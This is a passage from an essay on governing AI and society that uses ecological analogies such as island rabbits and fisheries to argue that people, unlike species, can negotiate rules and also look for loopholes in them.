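The people in this larger system can do things that no other species can. A regulator can ask firms how they would respond to a rule before it takes effect, and ask the public what it wants the rule to achieve. The managers of Macquarie Island could not consult its rabbits in this way. People can also promise to act against their immediate interest if others do the same, and pass laws that make the promise enforceable. In the hiring example, two firms did best in total when only one used the algorithm, although each gained by using it. Two competing species could not negotiate a better outcome, but firms can agree on a payment, or a legislature can set a rule.

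Managers of well-run fisheries controlled fish stocks by regulating fishers, who could understand a quota and face a fine for breaking it. Most of the adaptive parts of the system formed by AI and society are people or organisations run by people, so this kind of control can be used widely there.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) includes governance in a mathematical model of people and AI as partners that benefit each other. In simulations, too little governance could let one side dominate, and too much suppressed development. But the model is not based on field data, and it adds governance to the equations as a stabilising force. In practice, the people who govern are part of the system too. Companies lobby them, voters replace them, and they may use the same AI models as everyone else.

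Understanding a rule also helps people evade it. A company's lawyers can find a loophole in a law while it is still a draft, whereas insects become resistant to a poison only after it has killed many of them. Consultation on the draft gives firms more time to look for loopholes, but it also lets the regulator hear about them from competitors they would hurt.
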